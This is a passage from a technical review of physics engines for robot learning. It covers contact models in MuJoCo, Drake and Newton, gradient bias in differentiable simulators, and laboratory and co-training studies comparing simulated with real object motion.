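Here $K$ is the set of forces inside the friction cones, and $A$ gives the acceleration that each contact force produces. The term $a_u$ is the acceleration the contact points would have without contact forces, and $a_r$ is a target acceleration set by a virtual spring and damper. The positive term $R$ makes the contacts soft and the solution unique.

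For a single contact whose force stays inside the cone, the resulting acceleration is approximately

$$a=d\,a_r+(1-d)\,a_u,$$

where the setting $d$, which MuJoCo calls impedance, lies strictly between 0 and 1. A perfectly hard contact would need $d=1$, which the engine does not allow.

This formula predicts creeping slip. Along the surface, the target acceleration contains only damping, $a_r=-b\,v_T$, with no spring to pull the object back. A block on a slope therefore settles at the speed where the two terms cancel:

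$$v_T=\frac{1-d}{d}\cdot\frac{a_u}{b}.$$

With $d=0.95$, $b=100$ per second and a slope of 10 degrees, the block creeps downhill at 0.9 mm per second, or about 5 cm a minute. A real block with a friction coefficient of 0.3 would stay still until the slope reached almost 17 degrees. The same effect lets an object slide slowly out of a gripper that should hold it. MuJoCo has an optional "NoSlip" pass that solves for friction again with $R=0$, but its manual calls the pass an ad hoc correction and warns that it can cause instability when many contacts interact.

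Experts disagree about whether the softness is a defect. Le Lidec and colleagues call it a numerical trick with no physical purpose. In its defence, the MuJoCo manual states that all materials deform, that engineers often make a robot's contact surfaces soft on purpose, and that force and separating velocity do occur together when a compressed material pushes back. This is a fair defence of softness in the normal direction, but not of creep, because a rubber fingertip under a steady load shears a little and then normally holds. MuJoCo also scales $R$ to the inertia of the bodies rather than to a measured stiffness, so a developer who wants to reproduce how a particular rubber deforms has to fit the settings to it. The manual also acknowledges that MuJoCo assumes every object regains its shape before the next touch, so a second push into slow-recovering foam meets the wrong resistance.

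### Springs and pressure patches

Spring-and-damper contact, also called the penalty method, allows bodies to overlap and pushes them apart in proportion to the depth. Drake's *Compliant Point Contact*, a documentation page for the open-source Drake engine, gives the normal force as

$$f_N=k\,x_+\,(1+d\,\dot x)_+,$$

where $x$ is the depth, $\dot x$ the rate at which it grows, $k$ the stiffness and $d$ a damping constant unrelated to MuJoCo's. The subscript $+$ replaces negative values with zero, so the contact cannot pull.

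This model requires penetration, because without overlap there is no force to hold anything up. A one-kilogram block on a single spring sinks 1 mm if $k$ is about 9,800 newtons per metre. Reducing that to 0.01 mm takes a spring a hundred times stiffer, which oscillates ten times faster. The largest stable time step then falls from about 20 milliseconds to 2 for a simple explicit integrator, which computes forces only from the state at the start of each step. Drake's developers advise users to accept the largest penetration that is acceptable for their application. Drake's convex solvers handle high stiffness well because they compute the force and the new velocity together, but stiff materials still make the equations harder to solve.

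Modeling contact as a single point is another limitation. A steel ball touches a table almost at a point, but a box rests on its whole face and a soft fingertip spreads over a handle. A single contact point, even with friction, does not resist twisting, so an object pinched between two such points can swing freely about the line between them. Some developers place small spheres at the corners of a box to create several reliable contact points. MuJoCo can add torsional friction at each point, with a coefficient that corresponds roughly to the width of the contact patch.

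Pressure-patch contact computes the area over which two objects touch. *A pressure field model for fast, robust approximation of net contact force* (2019) introduced the idea, known in Drake as hydroelastic contact. Before the simulation starts, Drake assigns a pressure to every point inside a soft object, from zero at the surface to a maximum deep inside. When two objects overlap, the engine finds the surface where their pressures are equal and treats it as the contact patch. It then adds up the pressure over the patch to get a force and a torque, without computing how the material deforms.

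In *Velocity Level Approximation of Pressure Field Contact Patches*, Masterjohn, Guoy and colleagues (2021) adapted the model to fixed time steps and tested it on a coin that slides and spins at once. In theory, the ratio of the coin's sliding speed to its rim speed approaches 0.653 as it comes to rest, whatever its initial motion, and the simulation came within 1.3% of this. They also simulated an air-filled soft gripper holding a spatula by its handle. As the commanded grip force alternated between 16 newtons and 1 newton, the contact patch grew and shrank, and the gripper either held the spatula firmly or let it rotate in a controlled way. They considered this very difficult, if not impossible, to reproduce with point contacts.

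The pressure-field model keeps no record of deformation, so it can't represent buckling or folding, and a thin object pushed too deep may have no equal-pressure surface. Its stiffness values also differ from those of real hard materials. Steel has a Young's modulus of about 200 billion pascals, whereas Drake's documentation recommends 100,000 to 10 million pascals for its own stiffness parameter and reports no practical benefit from higher values. According to *Hydrosoft* (2025), a study of soft tactile contact, the original model also lacked static friction, and a later version added it but required a lot of computation to do so.

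### Collision shapes, solver limits and ambiguous forces

Even a good contact law can receive bad inputs from the collision software. Besides filling in the hollows of a mug, as described earlier, this software can misplace the contact points. The standard algorithms for convex shapes return one point per pair of objects, which makes a stack of boxes unstable. MuJoCo now extracts several points when flat faces meet, but these carry no information about the pressure in the areas between the points.

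Fixed time steps also let objects overlap before the engine detects the collision. A common remedy, Baumgarte correction, adds a separating velocity proportional to the overlap. This velocity can cause ejections like those in the RoboTwin benchmark.

Engines rarely solve their contact equations exactly. The MuJoCo manual reports that ten iterations of Gauss-Seidel give results practically indistinguishable from the exact answer for typical robot models. But when Le Lidec and colleagues simulated a one-tonne cube stacked on a one-gram cube, the methods that treat contacts one at a time failed to converge even after 10,000 iterations, and the motion became unrealistic. Methods that treat all contacts jointly handled the stack. A heavy arm pressing on a small, light part poses a milder version of the same problem.

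Some contact problems have more than one correct answer. When a block rests on a table on its four corners, its weight can be divided among them in many ways that all keep it still. Sideways friction forces at the corners can also cancel one another without moving the block. Gauss-Seidel solvers tended to leave such internal forces in the solution, as if something were stretching the block. These forces don't change the motion, so they don't affect a policy that uses only positions, but a policy that reads simulated force sensors would train on values that come from the solver's algorithm.

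Le Lidec and colleagues ran the same walking controller for Solo-12, a small four-legged robot, in simulation with several contact models. On flat ground with a friction coefficient of 0.9, the feet mostly stuck and the choice of model hardly changed the robot's speed. On ground with 10 cm bumps and a coefficient of 0.3, the feet slid often, and the robot's speeds under RaiSim's model and the convex model differed clearly from those under the full rigid-body contact laws. The study used those laws as its reference and did not test a real robot, so it does not show how closely any of the models matches real motion.

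Those laws are themselves idealised. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues (2017) fitted six models to recorded impacts. They traced the models' limits to the rigid-body approach itself and found the fitted parameters hard to interpret physically.

### Soft bodies

Cloth, cables, dough and soft fruit change shape too much for any of these contact models. The finite element method divides a body into small pieces, often tetrahedra. At each step, the engine computes how far each piece has stretched or sheared, converts this into stress using the material's properties, and applies the resulting forces at the corners where pieces meet. Particle methods represent the material as moving points. In the material point method, each particle carries mass, velocity and deformation. The engine transfers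 these to a temporary grid, computes the forces there, and returns the updated motion to the particles. Because the engine resets the grid at every step, the method works well for material that flows or tears.

Both approaches require a lot of computation. A rigid block has six degrees of freedom, three for position and three for rotation, while a soft block with 1,000 corner points has 3,000. Short time steps add to the work. An explicit method becomes unstable if a pressure wave can cross an element within one step. In a soft rubber with a stiffness of one million pascals and the density of water, pressure waves travel at about 30 metres per second, so elements 2 mm across need steps of roughly 60 microseconds. Halving the element size produces eight times as many elements and requires steps half as long, which multiplies the work by sixteen. Implicit methods permit longer steps but must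 solve a large system of equations at each one.

Engines save time by moving particles directly towards positions that satisfy constraints on length or volume, as extended position-based dynamics (XPBD) does. If the solver stops too early, simulated cloth stretches more than it should. A viewer may accept this in an animation, but a robot learning to fold shirts would train on cloth that stretches too much.

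### Gradients that mislead at contact

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the simulator reports only how well an attempt went. A differentiable simulator also computes how the result would change if the robot acted slightly differently. *Improving generalization of robot locomotion policies via Sharpness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2024) writes one step as $s_{t+1}=F(s_t,a_t)$ and works backwards from the final loss $L$, a number that measures how badly the attempt went:

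$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial a_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{t+1}}\frac{\partial F}{\partial a_t},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_t}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_{t+1}}\frac{\partial F}{\partial s_t}.$$

The same method works for physical parameters, so it is useful for system identification. If a real block stops after 3.2 cm and the simulated one after 4.2 cm, the derivative of stopping distance with respect to the friction coefficient shows how far to adjust the coefficient. The first correction raises it from 0.3 to 0.375, and the second raises it to 0.398, close to the true 0.4. *Backpropagating Through Simulation* (2026) cites earlier work in which such gradients substantially sped up parameter estimation.

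Gradients can mislead when the outcome changes abruptly. Suppose the table ends 5 cm from the release point and the goal is to stop the block as far along as possible without it falling off. At 0.5 metres per second, the gradient correctly indicates that a faster push will carry the block further. At 0.55 metres per second, the block travels 5.1 cm and falls off, which the gradient at lower speeds does not indicate.

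Suh, Simchowitz and colleagues analysed this problem in *Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2022). Training usually adds random noise to the actions and tries to improve the average result. One method estimates the direction of improvement by averaging the simulator's exact gradients over the noisy attempts. Another uses only the scores, shifting the policy towards actions that did better than average. For smooth motion, both estimates are correct on average, and the exact gradients usually need fewer attempts.

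The gradients can fail when the score is a step function. Suppose an attempt scores 1 if a ball clears a wall and 0 if it does not. Throwing harder raises the proportion of successes, so the average score has a nonzero slope. But each attempt has a gradient of zero, because a tiny change in the throw almost never changes the outcome, so the average of these gradients is also zero. The score-based estimate captures the slope because it compares throws that cleared the wall with throws that did not.

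Many simulators replace the jump in friction with a steep ramp, but the problem remains. Nearly all samples miss the ramp and have a gradient of zero, while a rare one lands on it and has a huge gradient. If one sample in a thousand has a gradient of 1,000 and the rest have zero, the true average is 1, but a batch of 100 samples will contain only zeros about 90% of the time. Because those samples are identical, the wrong estimate looks reliable. Suh and colleagues call this "empirical bias". More realistic friction needs a steeper ramp, which makes the gradient estimates worse.

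The predicted pattern appeared in small simulated tasks. When one block pushed another through a spring, exact gradients worked better if the spring was soft (a stiffness of 10 in the simulation's units), and the score-based estimate worked better if it was stiff (1,000). In a game resembling tennis, the policy trained on exact gradients kept missing many balls, while the score-based policy learned to return them. A mixture of the two estimates that gave more weight to the score-based one near a jump matched or slightly beat the score-based method on the tasks with jumps.

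The experiments used spring contacts and explicit collision times. Suh and colleagues expected stiffness to be less of a problem in optimisation-based engines such as MuJoCo, but expected edges and corners to still cause jumps. They left testing this to later work. The failure they describe is in how a policy learns, and it can occur even if the simulated motion is exactly right.

### The engines in late 2026

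The newest widely backed engine is Newton, an open-source project that NVIDIA, Google DeepMind and Disney Research develop under the Linux Foundation. Çelebi (2026) reported that version 1.0, released in March, moved the engine from beta to a stable platform. Newton runs on graphics processors and lets users choose among solvers. The main solver is MuJoCo Warp, which NVIDIA's *Newton Physics* describes as a version of MuJoCo optimised for NVIDIA hardware. Newton's documentation also lists other solvers, including XPBD, and NVIDIA's *Announcing Newton, an Open-Source Physics Engine for Robotics Simulation* describes coupling the material point method with rigid bodies.

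Isaac Lab, which has relied on PhysX, can now also run Newton. NVIDIA's *Train a Quadruped Locomotion Policy and Simulate Cloth Manipulation* uses Isaac Lab with Newton to train a walking robot and to simulate an industrial arm folding clothes.

MuJoCo added a "discrete" integrator in September 2026. It solves for the contact forces and the new velocity together and remains stable with stiff springs at time steps that would make the older integrators diverge. But it damps motion more than it should, especially at longer steps, and it softens contact springs that are too stiff for the chosen step. The developers still describe it as subject to change.

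Genesis, another engine for robot learning, uses the pyramid. Genesis' *Rigid constraint model* describes how each contact point becomes four constraints, one for each edge. According to an older page, Genesis' *Rigid Collision Resolution*, more edges would reduce the slight directional bias but require more computation. MuJoCo offers both the pyramid and the round cone. According to its manual, the pyramid made fine grasping difficult in earlier versions.

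Drake's documentation recommends modeling contact with pressure patches instead of points unless requirements such as speed rule them out. Masterjohn and colleagues tested pressure patches on a simulated robot that flips a pancake with a spatula. Refining the meshes raised the average number of contact constraints per step from 230 to about 1,500, and the growth rate they measured for solver time implies a roughly elevenfold increase. The robot completed the task at every resolution, even when the mesh reduced the spatula's round handle to a box. Controllers that their colleagues developed in the simulator also worked on the real robot.

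NVIDIA's *Newton Adds Contact-Rich Manipulation and Locomotion Capabilities for Industrial Robotics* says that most engines trade speed for realism and that Newton is designed to provide both. Faster hardware eases this tradeoff because developers can use the extra speed for shorter time steps or finer collision shapes. But running MuJoCo's equations on a graphics processor does not add the physics they omit. Because MuJoCo's method has spread, two engines may also agree because they use the same soft contacts, so their agreement is weak evidence that either matches real contact.

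## Laboratory comparisons of simulated and real object motion

Researchers test how closely a physics engine matches reality by comparing its output with recordings of real objects. They measure an object's initial state and the forces acting on it, simulate a copy with the same initial state and forces, and track how far the two paths diverge. No control policy is involved, so any mismatch comes from the engine, its parameter values or errors in the recording.

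### Tossing a cube onto a table

*Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts* (Acosta, Yang and Posa, 2021) compared three engines with 550 recorded tosses of a 370-gram acrylic cube, 10 cm wide, onto a wooden table. For each engine, an optimiser searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that best reproduced the tosses, by minimising a score that combined the squared errors in position and rotation over each path.

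| Engine | Average position error | Average rotation error | Best-fitting friction (measured: 0.18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 1.4 cm | 16.5° | 0.10 |
| Bullet | 1.5 cm | 16.5° | 0.36 |
| MuJoCo | 2.5 cm | 21.7° | 0.22 |

The rotation errors varied widely from toss to toss, with standard deviations of 20 degrees or more. The real cube bounced slightly, leaving the table at about an eighth of its impact speed, and Drake and Bullet produced even less bounce. The difference hardly mattered on most tosses, but occasionally the simulated cube slid where the real one bounced, and the two settled on different faces.

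MuJoCo's soft contacts spread each impact over a longer time with a lower peak force, so the cube lost energy too slowly. Acosta and colleagues could correct this for a single toss by tuning the simulator, but they found no setting that improved the average across all tosses.

The fitted friction values are harder to interpret because they partly compensate for whatever else the contact model gets wrong. A tilt test gave a friction coefficient of 0.18, but Bullet matched the tosses best at twice that value and Drake at little more than half. The error was sensitive to friction in all three engines, so a developer who entered the measured value would have got worse results. By contrast, any stiffness above a certain threshold worked about equally well, provided MuJoCo and Bullet also had enough damping.

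Acosta and colleagues also replayed 22 jumps by Cassie, a two-legged robot. They fed the measured motor torques into Drake and MuJoCo and compared 50 milliseconds of motion around each landing. Both engines closely reproduced the vertical speed of the pelvis. The engines did worse when the robot landed on the backs of its feet, because the simulated body twisted too much. This may have happened because both engines used point contacts, which do not resist twisting.

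The engines captured most of the motion in both experiments. But fitting and evaluation used the same 550 tosses, so the errors in the table may be lower than they would be on new tosses.

### How much a repeated push varies

An error of 1.4 cm means little without knowing how much the real outcome varies. Suppose repeated pushes leave a mug at positions $x$ with mean $m$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. A deterministic simulator predicts the same position $c$ every time, so its mean squared error is

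$$\mathbb{E}\|x-c\|^2=\sigma^2+\|m-c\|^2.$$

If an object's real positions across repeated trials have a standard deviation of 5 mm, no single prediction can have a root-mean-square error below 5 mm. A simulator whose prediction is 5 mm from the average position has an error of about 7.1 mm, and perfect physics would reduce that only to 5 mm.

The best-known data on this come from MIT. For *More than a Million Ways to Be Pushed* (2016), Yu, Bauza and colleagues used an industrial robot arm with a cylindrical rod to push steel objects across flat surfaces. They varied the surface material, the object's shape, the contact point, and the direction, speed and acceleration of the push. *Let's Push Things Forward* (2019), a survey of robot pushing, reports that the dataset has more than a million samples of position and force. Each sample is one reading during a push, so there were far fewer pushes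 than samples.

The dataset includes runs of 2,000 nominally identical pushes, each 15 cm long at 2 cm per second. The resulting paths diverged, sometimes into separate groups. Bauza and Rodriguez (2017), in *A probabilistic data-driven model for planar pushing*, treated this spread as random. They repeated each of a set of 1 cm pushes 100 times and found that outcomes varied more for some pushes than for others. They then trained a model to predict the average outcome and its variance. With about 100 samples, the model already outperformed the standard equations on average.

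Ma and Rodriguez (2018), in *Friction Variability in Planar Pushing Data*, traced much of the spread to friction that varied with the direction of sliding. Each push was identical relative to the object, but the robot then dragged the object back by an off-centre ring, which left it facing a different way on the table. The next push therefore slid it across the surface in a different direction, and its path could bend one way or another. When Ma and Rodriguez plotted how far the object turned against its starting orientation, the points lay close to a single curve for each material. There was more scatter on two plastics, ABS and Delrin, probably because hundreds of pushes had worn the surface.

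A deterministic simulator could therefore predict much of what looked random, but it would need direction-dependent friction. Simulators often assume friction is the same in every direction, so a simulated push moves an object along the same path relative to its starting orientation, whichever way it faces. A developer would also have to measure the surface's directional friction and remeasure it as the surface wears. Ma and Rodriguez conclude that the variability is explainable but unavoidable in practice. MIT's Omnipush dataset later covered more varied objects, recording 250 pushes for each of 250 objects that differ in shape and weight distribution.

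Some researchers avoid real-world variation by testing engines against textbook problems with known solutions. *Physically Accurate Rigid-Body Dynamics in Particle-Based Simulation* (Abderezaei, Nechyporenko and colleagues, 2026) uses seven, including a box sliding under a constant force. These tests isolate numerical errors, but an engine could pass all seven and still mispredict the MIT pushes, because the solutions assume simple friction.

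### Do the older findings hold for current engines?

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026) made the broadest recent comparison in *GAUGE*, testing Isaac Sim 6.0, Genesis 1.12 and Newton 1.3 on 14 laboratory tasks. They performed each real task 20 times in front of motion-capture cameras. They also measured properties such as friction, bounce and stiffness in separate experiments, entered those values into the engines and left the other settings at their defaults. The results therefore show how well the engines perform without tuning, whereas the cube-toss study shows how well an engine can perform after fitting.

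The score in the table below accounts for natural variation by dividing the simulator's error by the typical error of a single real trial, with both errors measured from the average real trajectory. A score of 1 means that the simulation is about as far from the average as a typical real trial.

| Task | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
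| Metal cube on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Plastic wedges and pyramids falling into grooves | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Bouncing rubber ball | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |
| Stretching satin | 0.73 | 1.51 | 0.73 |
| Satin sagging under its own weight | 7.94 | 11.73 | 19.90 |
| Flinging satin | 128.26 | 8.54 | 9.25 |
| Stretching soft foam | 16.15 | 10.05 | 15.46 |
| Shearing soft foam | 26.13 | 15.26 | 26.57 |
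| Twisting soft foam | 17.14 | 10.86 | 16.78 |
| Bending soft foam | 10.71 | 14.43 | 10.37 |

As in 2021, an engine can simulate a rigid object's sliding well and its bounce poorly. In Newton's cradle, the row of hanging metal balls, Isaac Sim and the Newton engine transferred only about a fifth to a quarter as much momentum as the real device, and Genesis produced no valid run. Newton, which used MuJoCo's solver for rigid objects, did worst in both sliding tests. Its soft friction might have contributed, but Wang and colleagues did not isolate the cause. They did not test Drake or Bullet.

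NVIDIA's simulators have improved. Acosta and colleagues left out the earlier Isaac Gym because users could not adjust the softness of its contacts and it fitted the tosses poorly. The newer Isaac Sim had the lowest errors of the three current engines in the turntable and groove tests.

The scores exaggerate some differences because they divide each error by how much the real motion varied from trial to trial. The ball's bounce varied much less than the cube's sliding, so the same absolute error produces a higher score in the ball test. Isaac Sim's score for the ball is about 26 times its score for the sliding cube, but its error before the division was only about 3.6 times as large.

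Simulation settings may also partly explain the failure on impacts. Wang and colleagues ran the rigid-body tests at 180 steps per second, while Acosta and colleagues used 1,480. At the lower rate, a whole impact can fall within a single step.

For the pendulum, Isaac Sim and Newton gave periods about 10% too long, and Genesis gave one almost two and a half times too long. A swinging pendulum involves no contact and has a simple equation of motion, so errors this large may come more from how the scene was built than from the engines' physics.

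### Cloth, foam and a soft gripper

Errors for soft materials are larger and harder to predict from one motion to the next. Isaac Sim and Newton reproduced the slow stretching of satin to within the variation between real trials, but Isaac Sim's score rose to 128 when the same fabric was flung. Genesis, which used a position-based method for cloth, did worst at stretching and best at flinging.

Wang and colleagues measured cloth error by comparing Gaussian curvature, the product of the largest and smallest curvatures at a point. This measure can't distinguish a tightly rolled sheet from a loosely rolled one, because a sheet rolled into a tube curves in only one direction and so has zero Gaussian curvature. It also doesn't account for the cloth's position. A simulated shirt with the right wrinkles could score well even if it landed in the wrong place, which would matter for a robot trying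 to pick it up.

For foam, the researchers compared the areas of triangles between markers on the surface, and every engine's error was at least ten times the natural variation. Some of the error may come from simplified material properties. The foam's stiffness value came from the initial, linear part of its response to compression, and the cloth models assumed equal stiffness in every direction. The engine comparison omits the dataset's rope-winding task.

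*PhyVisGen* measured a soft gripper, 3D-printed from flexible plastic, as it handled a beaker, a flask and a dish. The real and simulated robots followed the same commands, and a camera on the wrist of each recorded the gripper. For every pair of images, the researchers outlined the gripper and divided the area shared by the two outlines by the total area that they covered together:

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{|\text{real}\cap\text{simulated}|}{|\text{real}\cup\text{simulated}|}.$$

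The average overlap was 83% for both the beaker and the flask and 85% for the dish, compared with 39%, 45% and 56% in Isaac Sim. If two outlines have equal areas, an overlap of 83% means that about 9% of each lies outside the other, and an overlap of 39% means that about 44% does.

This is strong evidence that a simulator should let a soft gripper bend, but it is not a fair ranking of soft-body solvers. Isaac Sim had no ready-made soft gripper attached to a robot arm, so the researchers modelled its gripper as rigid. Outlines also do not show force, since two fingers can have the same shape but grip with different strengths.

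Policies trained only on *PhyVisGen* data later succeeded in 65% to 95% of trials on five real tasks. No comparison policy was trained with the rigid gripper, so these results do not show how much of the success came from simulating the deformation.

### Estimating friction and bounce from video

The engines in these tests needed measured properties, and most developers have no laboratory to measure them in. A video can sometimes supply them. If an object slides down a slope of angle $\theta$ with acceleration $a$, its friction coefficient is

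$$\mu=\frac{g\sin\theta-a}{g\cos\theta}.$$

An object that slides down a 20-degree slope with an acceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared has a friction coefficient of about 0.20. Dividing a ball's time in the air after a bounce by its time in the air before that bounce gives the coefficient of restitution, the fraction of its speed the ball keeps. A pendulum's period gives its length.

*Real2Worlds2Real* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) automates this kind of estimation with an AI agent. The agent identifies which properties can be estimated from a video, runs simulations with candidate values and adjusts them until the simulated motion matches the recording. On seven tasks covering friction, restitution and pendulum length, its estimates were off by 4.2% on average. The error was 119.4% for PhysX's default values, 25.0% for handbook values supplied by a language model, and 24.4% for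 tracking the object and applying textbook formulas.

The estimates also predicted motion in new trials with the same objects and surfaces, with an average error of 2.6%, compared with 83.1% for the PhysX defaults and 13.1% for the tracking method. Some of the other methods did not cover all seven tasks, so the averages are not strictly comparable.

This result makes default parameters hard to defend when a suitable recording exists, but it is less conclusive about simulators, because Gu and colleagues predicted the new trials with textbook equations rather than a physics engine. The cube tosses suggest that this difference matters, since Bullet and Drake were most accurate with friction values other than the true one. The seven tasks also left out mass, which the system can estimate from the object's volume and an assumed density.

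### What a matched trajectory can predict

Researchers can estimate a parameter from a recording only if it affects the recorded motion. Cassie's feet did not slip on landing, so the jumps revealed little about friction. MuJoCo's stiffness setting also made almost no difference, probably because damping supplied most of the force during the brief impact. Damping supplies no force when a robot stands still, so a simulated robot with settings fitted to landings could then sink too far into the floor.

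Values fitted in one physics engine can also fail in another. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Genie Sim Benchmark*, recorded a real robot handling five objects, once each, and replayed its commands in simulation. They fitted a sponge's contact settings in MuJoCo by trying 120 candidates. When they transferred the fitted settings to PhysX, the average error rose from 2.6 cm to 52 cm, and the simulated gripper failed to lift the sponge. The gripper lifted it once they gave PhysX its own contact settings, and after they also refitted the friction, the error was 2.7 cm.

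The parameters fitted for a kettle did carry over to PhysX, reducing the error there from 3.9 to 2.6 cm. The fit had also adjusted the kettle's shape, centre of mass and starting angle. These have the same meaning in every engine, but a contact setting may not.

These replays apply fixed forces or commands without feedback, and errors of a few centimetres may still be harmless to a policy that uses feedback. In the same study, Yang and colleagues also ran policies on 14 robot-task pairings, both in simulation and in reality. On a scale from 0 to 1, the simulated and real scores differed by an average of 0.055 before the researchers fitted the simulator's physical parameters and 0.044 afterwards. The gap narrowed for eight pairings, widened for one and stayed the same for five.

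Those policies, however, had learned from real demonstrations, so they could not exploit the simulator's errors during training. A simulator accurate enough to test such a policy may not be accurate enough to train one by trial and error.

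## Experiments that vary visual and physical realism separately

Laboratory tests measure how far a simulated object strays from a real one, but not how much that error hurts the performance of a policy trained on it. To measure that effect, researchers build versions of a simulator that differ in one respect, train a policy in each and compare the results. Three large studies that did this had different results. Better physics helped more than better images when a robot pushed a block, but the reverse was true when large pretrained models did table-top tasks. Legged robots navigated buildings best after training with almost no simulated physics.

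### Pushing a T-shaped block

Wei, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) studied co-training on real and simulated demonstrations of a single task in *Empirical Analysis of Sim-and-Real Cotraining Of Diffusion Policies For Planar Pushing*. A robot arm uses a cylindrical rod to push a flat T-shaped block to a marked position and angle, guided by one camera overhead and another on its wrist. A person steered the robot to record the real demonstrations, and a planning program produced the simulated ones. The policy was a diffusion network, which turns random numbers into a sequence of actions by removing noise in steps.

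The researchers tested more than 40 policies on the real robot, in over 800 trials. With only 10 real demonstrations, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials, and the best mixture of real and simulated data raised this to 14. With 50 real demonstrations, adding simulated data raised the number of successes from 10 to 19. With 150, the policy succeeded every time without simulated data. Twenty trials leave a wide margin of error, but chance is unlikely to explain gains this large.

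To vary the simulator's realism, which those trials had not done, Wei and colleagues trained about 200 more policies using a second simulator in place of the real world. This target simulator had warm light, shadows and the full physics of the Drake engine. The ordinary simulator had white light, no shadows and quasi-static physics, which ignores momentum, so the block stops the moment the rod does. Because both environments were simulated, the researchers could remove one difference at a time and run up to 200 trials per policy. For these comparisons, each policy learned from 50 demonstrations in the target simulator and 2,000 in the ordinary one.

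Giving the ordinary simulator the target's physics made the policy 15.5% better. Making its physics even less accurate, by moving the 16.5 cm tall block's centre of mass by up to 6 cm, reduced performance comparatively little. Success also tended to fall as the colours and camera angle moved away from the target's, although a uniform shift in the objects' colours had the least effect of all the changes.

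Wei and colleagues caution that visual and physical shifts have no common unit. Nobody can say how many centimetres of error in the centre of mass equal a given error in colour, so the researchers could only choose ranges that seemed representative. Completely removing a difference avoids part of the problem, because zero difference means the same thing for images and physics. But the gain still depends on how large the difference was at the start, and the researchers had designed both differences.

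Adding more simulated data also brought diminishing returns. According to the fitted trend, doubling the number of simulated demonstrations cut the error in the policy's predicted actions by about 18%, while doubling the number of demonstrations from the target world cut it by about 33%.

### Why perfect images made the policy worse

When Wei and colleagues removed every visual difference between the two simulators but left the physics different, success fell slightly. The mug example from earlier sections shows how this can happen. In a quasi-static simulator, the mug stops when the finger stops, so a good demonstration pushes it all the way to the mark. In a simulator with momentum and a friction coefficient of 0.2, a mug released at half a metre per second slides another 6.4 cm, so a good demonstration stops the finger 6.4 cm before the mark. The policy can learn which action suits each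 simulator if the two look different, but if they look the same, its training data pair the same image with two contradictory actions, and nothing in the image indicates which is correct.

To test whether the policies' internal activations differ between real and simulated scenes, the researchers trained probes, small classifiers that use those activations to predict which kind of scene the policy was given. The probes were right every time with the activations that encode the images, and 74% to 93% of the time with those from the policy's last layer. A layer cannot recover information that earlier layers have discarded, so the policies had preserved the distinction almost up to the point of choosing an action. This suggests that the policies may use the distinction but does not prove it, because a network can carry information that it does not use.

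In a further experiment, making the images identical raised success only once the physics matched. While the physics differed, identical images lowered success, and giving the policy an explicit label for each world restored what it had lost. This problem is specific to co-training, since a policy trained purely in simulation has no second set of actions to confuse with the first.

Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies*, found the same pattern in simulated tasks that require grasping. They built target worlds that differed from the training simulator in appearance only, in physics only (mass, friction and size), or in both. In tasks that involved fitting a nut over a peg or tidying away a mug, policies did worse with the physical difference alone than with both differences. The visual difference apparently helped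 the policies separate the actions for the training simulator from those for the target world.

Their analysis explains why. Early in the removal of noise, the weight that an ideal diffusion policy gives to the real examples is approximately

$$\hat w=\frac{wK_r}{wK_r+(1-w)K_s},$$

where $w$ is the weight on real data in training. $K_r$ and $K_s$ measure how closely the current observation matches the real and the simulated examples inside the network. Suppose that $w$ is 0.1 and the robot is operating in the real world. If both sets match equally well, the real examples receive only 10% of the weight. If the simulated examples match a tenth as well, the real ones receive 53%, and if they match a hundredth as well, 92%. At that point the policy learns little from the simulation. The useful region is in between, where simulated scenes are similar enough to teach and different enough to recognise.

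Lei and colleagues used this idea to improve co-training on a real robot. They labelled each example as real or simulated and trained the rest of the network's representation to be similar for both. Over three tasks, with the best data mixture for each, this method succeeded in 63 of 90 trials, compared with 46 for ordinary co-training and 25 for real data alone. However, two of the tasks suffered most when only the physics differed. Their probes still distinguished the two domains almost perfectly in that condition, so a classifier can evidently find a difference that the policy does not use.

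### Pretrained models and distorted physics

In *Grounding Sim-to-Real Generalization in Robotic Manipulation*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues came to the opposite conclusion about images and physics. They trained a vision-language-action model, a large network that takes images and a written instruction and outputs robot actions. The training used 100 simulated demonstrations per task in RoboTwin and no real data, and they then ran the model on a real robot. The study took more than 10,000 real trials, in which they also changed the background, lighting, objects and clutter.

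The low rendering setting used conventional graphics. The medium setting added ray tracing, which follows simulated light as it bounces around the scene, and the high setting traced more light paths and removed the remaining graininess. The physics comparison used the high rendering setting and changed only three of the simulator's normal values. Gravity fell from 9.81 to 0.05 metres per second squared, the friction coefficient fell from 0.5 to 0.001, and restitution, or bounciness, rose from 0 to 0.2.

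The table gives the share of real trials that succeeded, calculated from the study's trial counts. Each figure is based on 260 trials, or 520 for the cup.

| Task | High images, normal physics | Medium images, normal physics | Low images, normal physics | High images, distorted physics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Click a bell | 49.6% | 46.2% | 13.1% | 40.4% |
| Place a cup on a coaster | 41.0% | 23.1% | 14.6% | 36.2% |
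| Hit a block with a hammer | 11.5% | 7.7% | 0% | 2.7% |
| Stack two bowls | 63.1% | 55.0% | 41.9% | 59.2% |
| Pick up two bottles | 23.8% | 19.2% | 6.2% | 11.9% |
| Average of the tasks | 37.8% | 30.2% | 15.2% | 30.1% |

Low-quality images reduced success more than distorted physics did on every task. Better images raised the average success rate from 15% to 38%, which is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that visual realism contributes little to transfer. Jin and colleagues also conclude that rendering beyond the medium setting adds little. Their counts support this for the bell task but not for the cup task, where success rose from 23% to 41%. On average, moving from medium- to high-quality images improved success about as much as restoring normal physics.

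Surprisingly, the policies trained on distorted physics had some success. With those values, an object nudged at one centimetre per second would slide for a metre instead of a hundredth of a millimetre. The demonstrations probably depended very little on such effects. RoboTwin's scripted expert plans a path to each object, and the policy learns to copy the resulting joint angles. The path to a cup depends much more on where the cup is than on how slippery it is.

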